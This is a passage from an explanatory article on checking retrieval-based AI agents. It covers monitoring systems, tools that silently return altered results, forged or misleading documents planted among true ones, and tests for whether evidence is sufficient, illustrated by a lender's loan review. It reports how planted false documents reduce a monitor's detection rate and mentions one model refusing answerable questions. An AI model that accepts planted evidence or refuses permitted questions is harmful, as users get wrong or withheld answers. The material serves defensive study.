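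CHARM, Mishra's monitoring system, also did worse in a test where each run included three false documents that closely resembled the correct one. Its detection rate fell from 91.2% to 84.1%, and its false-positive rate was 7.8%, compared with 5.3% in the main evaluation. The component that looks for sudden changes in meaning was affected most, because a false document that resembles the correct one causes little change.

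### When a tool returns the wrong result

A retrieval agent may also get figures from a database or spreadsheet. If the software returns a wrong figure without an error message, a checker that treats the output as a source will pass it.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested this with small data-analysis tasks. In one, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name. The table stays correct, so the agent can find the right answer by checking the rows. Across 118 tasks, altered results cut the success rate of GPT-based agents by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework.

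Tao and Yin then compared several ways to recover, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Method | Correct answers with altered results |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| A second attempt from scratch | 100% |
| A second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% |
| Both attempts get a list of things to check, and the second verifies the first | 97% |

Simply trying again did best, but the program altered only the first suitable result, so later queries could return correct data. Scoring errors may also partly explain the low score for verification. On a separate set of 20 tasks, the automatic scorer gave verification 80%, while two human reviewers gave it 100%.

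Another experiment controlled what the tool returned on a second attempt. The agent had already answered 24 questions about public datasets incorrectly, based on an altered result. The tool then returned either the correct result or the altered one again, and in each case the agent made two fresh attempts at each question and reviewed its earlier work twice. With the correct result, all 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews succeeded. With the altered result, all 96 fresh attempts and reviews failed. The agent could still have found the right answer, for example by checking an altered average against the sum and the count, but it never successfully ran such a query.

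Agents handled misleading retrieval better than two other faults. Averaged over nine combinations of model and framework, they completed 69% of tasks correctly when the tool returned passages that supported a wrong conclusion. They completed 58% correctly when it put the wrong name in a ranking, and 50% when it returned a wrongly scaled total or average.

Checking was less effective against misleading passages than against the two numerical faults. Agents checked the evidence in 44% of runs with misleading passages and recovered in 35%. With the numerical faults, they checked in about one run in five and recovered at almost the same rate. This is probably because an agent can settle a disputed total by adding up the rows, while another search may return more text that supports the same wrong conclusion. These averages come from different tasks, so they can't establish the cause.

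### Comparing independent sources

Tao and Yin point out that none of their tasks offered a second, independent source. Rereading a table can expose a faulty tool but not an error in the table itself. The lender would need something like Marlow's bank statements to discover that the accounts leave out a loan.

The value of a second source depends on where it got its information. Suppose each source has a probability e of being wrong about a figure, and the second source has a probability c of having simply copied the first. If their errors are otherwise independent, the chance that both are wrong is

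e × (c + (1 − c)e).

If each source has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that two sources are both wrong is 0.25% if the second never copies the first, 2.6% if it copies half the time, and 5% if it always copies. Comparing two independent sources would also usually reveal the problem, because they rarely contain the same wrong figure, whereas a copy always agrees with its original.

Copying between documents can be hard to see. A credit agency may take its figure for Marlow's debt from Marlow's published accounts, and a trade magazine may take the figure from the agency. The lender then has three documents that agree, but all three omit the same loan. A gate should therefore record where each document got its figure and count these three as one source.

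When independent sources disagree, the comparison shows that something is wrong but not which source to believe. The gate should forward both figures, or hold the report until someone explains the difference. The sales workflow described earlier showed that agents don't reliably do this unprompted.

### Dates, authority and a trusted collection

Source dates help most with outdated documents. A rule could reject any debt figure more than a year old, or require the retrieval agent to look for newer accounts. These errors seem fairly easy to fix if the newer information is available. When Tao and Yin's tools returned outdated descriptions of the data, agents checked in 67% of runs and recovered in 65%. The rule has to use the date the figure applies to, though, because accounts published in September 2026 may describe debts at the end of 2025. The newest document also isn't always the best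 one, since in Marlow's folder it could be the forged letter.

Another option is to give more weight to credible sources. *ReliableRAG* (2026) does this and includes a test with three false documents that all support the same wrong answer. If the system retrieves only one or two true documents, a simple majority vote would choose the wrong answer. In the test's ideal setting, Wikipedia-based documents get a credibility score of 10 and the false ones get 1. This gives an upper limit on performance, because a real system has no advance information about which documents are false. In the other setting, a model assigns the scores.

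A model that judges credibility from the text can wrongly accept a document because it has a convincing letterhead. Zhu and colleagues found that apparent authority affects what agents accept as true. How the lender obtained the document is better evidence. A letter that came directly from the bank deserves more trust than one the applicant uploaded, even if the two look identical. Documents from an authoritative source can still be inaccurate, as with the accounts that omit the director's loan, which a qualified accountant prepared.

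A checker can avoid doubtful documents by searching a separate, trusted collection. For some errors, CHARM uses a second agent with a different model. This agent receives only the original question and the disputed claim, and searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of the main collection. Mishra reports that the second agent resolved 95.2% of the detected errors it handled, compared with 88.4% for a fresh search of the main collection. CHARM sends different errors to each method, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The second agent also doubles the computation required.

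A fixed copy goes out of date, and Wikipedia is unlikely to have a page on Marlow. The lender could instead use an official company register, which would help it detect altered accounts or accounts that belong to a similarly named company. But if the register simply holds the accounts that Marlow filed, the director's loan will be missing there too.

### Facts that never reach the report

A report can mislead even when every document is true and every claim is grounded. Suppose the retrieval agent correctly reports Marlow's debt, sales and cash, but never opens a court notice in the same folder showing that a customer is suing Marlow for £3 million. A grounding check tests the claims in the report, so it would not flag the missing lawsuit.

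Search tools don't reliably warn of such gaps. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, note that a search by meaning always returns its closest passages, even if the answer isn't in the collection. A fact can also be lost after the search has found it, if the system cuts the retrieved text to fit the prompt. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined questions for which the search had found every necessary paragraph. In 27% of cases, the answer was lost when the system packed the text into the prompt. A check for missing evidence should therefore look at the text the model actually receives.

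*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether the evidence is complete enough. A question has *sufficient context* if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in that context. Unlike a grounding check, this test doesn't need an answer, so it can run before the retrieval agent writes anything.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what causes the error is relevant, but only one that names CERN is sufficient to answer the question.

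Contradictory evidence also counts as insufficient unless the documents give enough information to resolve the contradiction. The test could therefore catch the conflict between £4.2 million and £4.9 million that a grounding check would miss. But it doesn't test whether the documents are true. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow a sufficient context to contain a wrong answer, so the forged letter would count as sufficient evidence that the bank had extended the loan.

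Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples when it applied this test. In the same study, Gemma, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no documents and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient documents may have been harder, but the difference is large. Irrelevant or incomplete text seems to make a model more willing to answer.

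Blocking every answer with insufficient context would also stop some correct ones. The larger models in the study were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases, mostly because they had learned the answer in training or could guess it. This matters less to a lender, since Marlow's private figures wouldn't be in a model's training data and a correct guess is still ungrounded. For general use, Joren and colleagues combined the test with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the model answered.

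### How well systems notice a gap

Telling a model to admit when evidence is missing doesn't work well, at least for small and medium-sized open models. Chen and colleagues told twelve such models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. When the evidence was insufficient, the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions. Phi-4, which had the lowest rate, also refused 18.3% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer.

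Their own checker, RINSE, combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage seems to contain an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages together as sufficient. The team measured how often a checker scored sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in matched pairs, where guessing would give 0.5. RINSE scored 0.837, and GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, scored 0.784. Because GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, many of its pairs were ties, which counted as half right. On passages from real search tools, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.813 for RINSE and 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna.

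Using RINSE to decide whether the twelve models were allowed to answer a question had a modest benefit. The models answered 51.1% of questions with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%, but they also answered fewer of the questions with sufficient evidence (78.3%, down from 86.1%).

A system can also use the verdict to search again. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a model lists the missing facts. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a similar step in a commercial Google product. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions, but the first search finds only the medications and diet. A "Sufficient Context Agent" compares the question with the retrieved passages and a rough draft of the answer, then reports that the allergy information is missing. It suggests searching for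 "rashes" or "adverse events", and the next search finds the information.

Google tested the system on 824 questions that required several facts. It answered 90.1% correctly, according to a model judge, even when it had to choose among four document collections. Google also reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. The system differs from standard retrieval in several ways, including how it plans and rewrites searches, so these results don't show how much the check for missing evidence contributed.

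All these checks depend on the question asked. The doctor asked about allergies, so the system could detect that allergy information was missing. If the decision agent asks only how much Marlow owes, the accounts are sufficient and the lawsuit remains undiscovered. The lender could write a fixed list of questions for every loan, including whether anyone is suing the company, and require sufficient evidence for each. The retrieval agent would then have to find the court notice or report that it had no evidence either way. The list would still omit anything its writer hadn't thought to ask, such as whether the founder's previous company went bankrupt.
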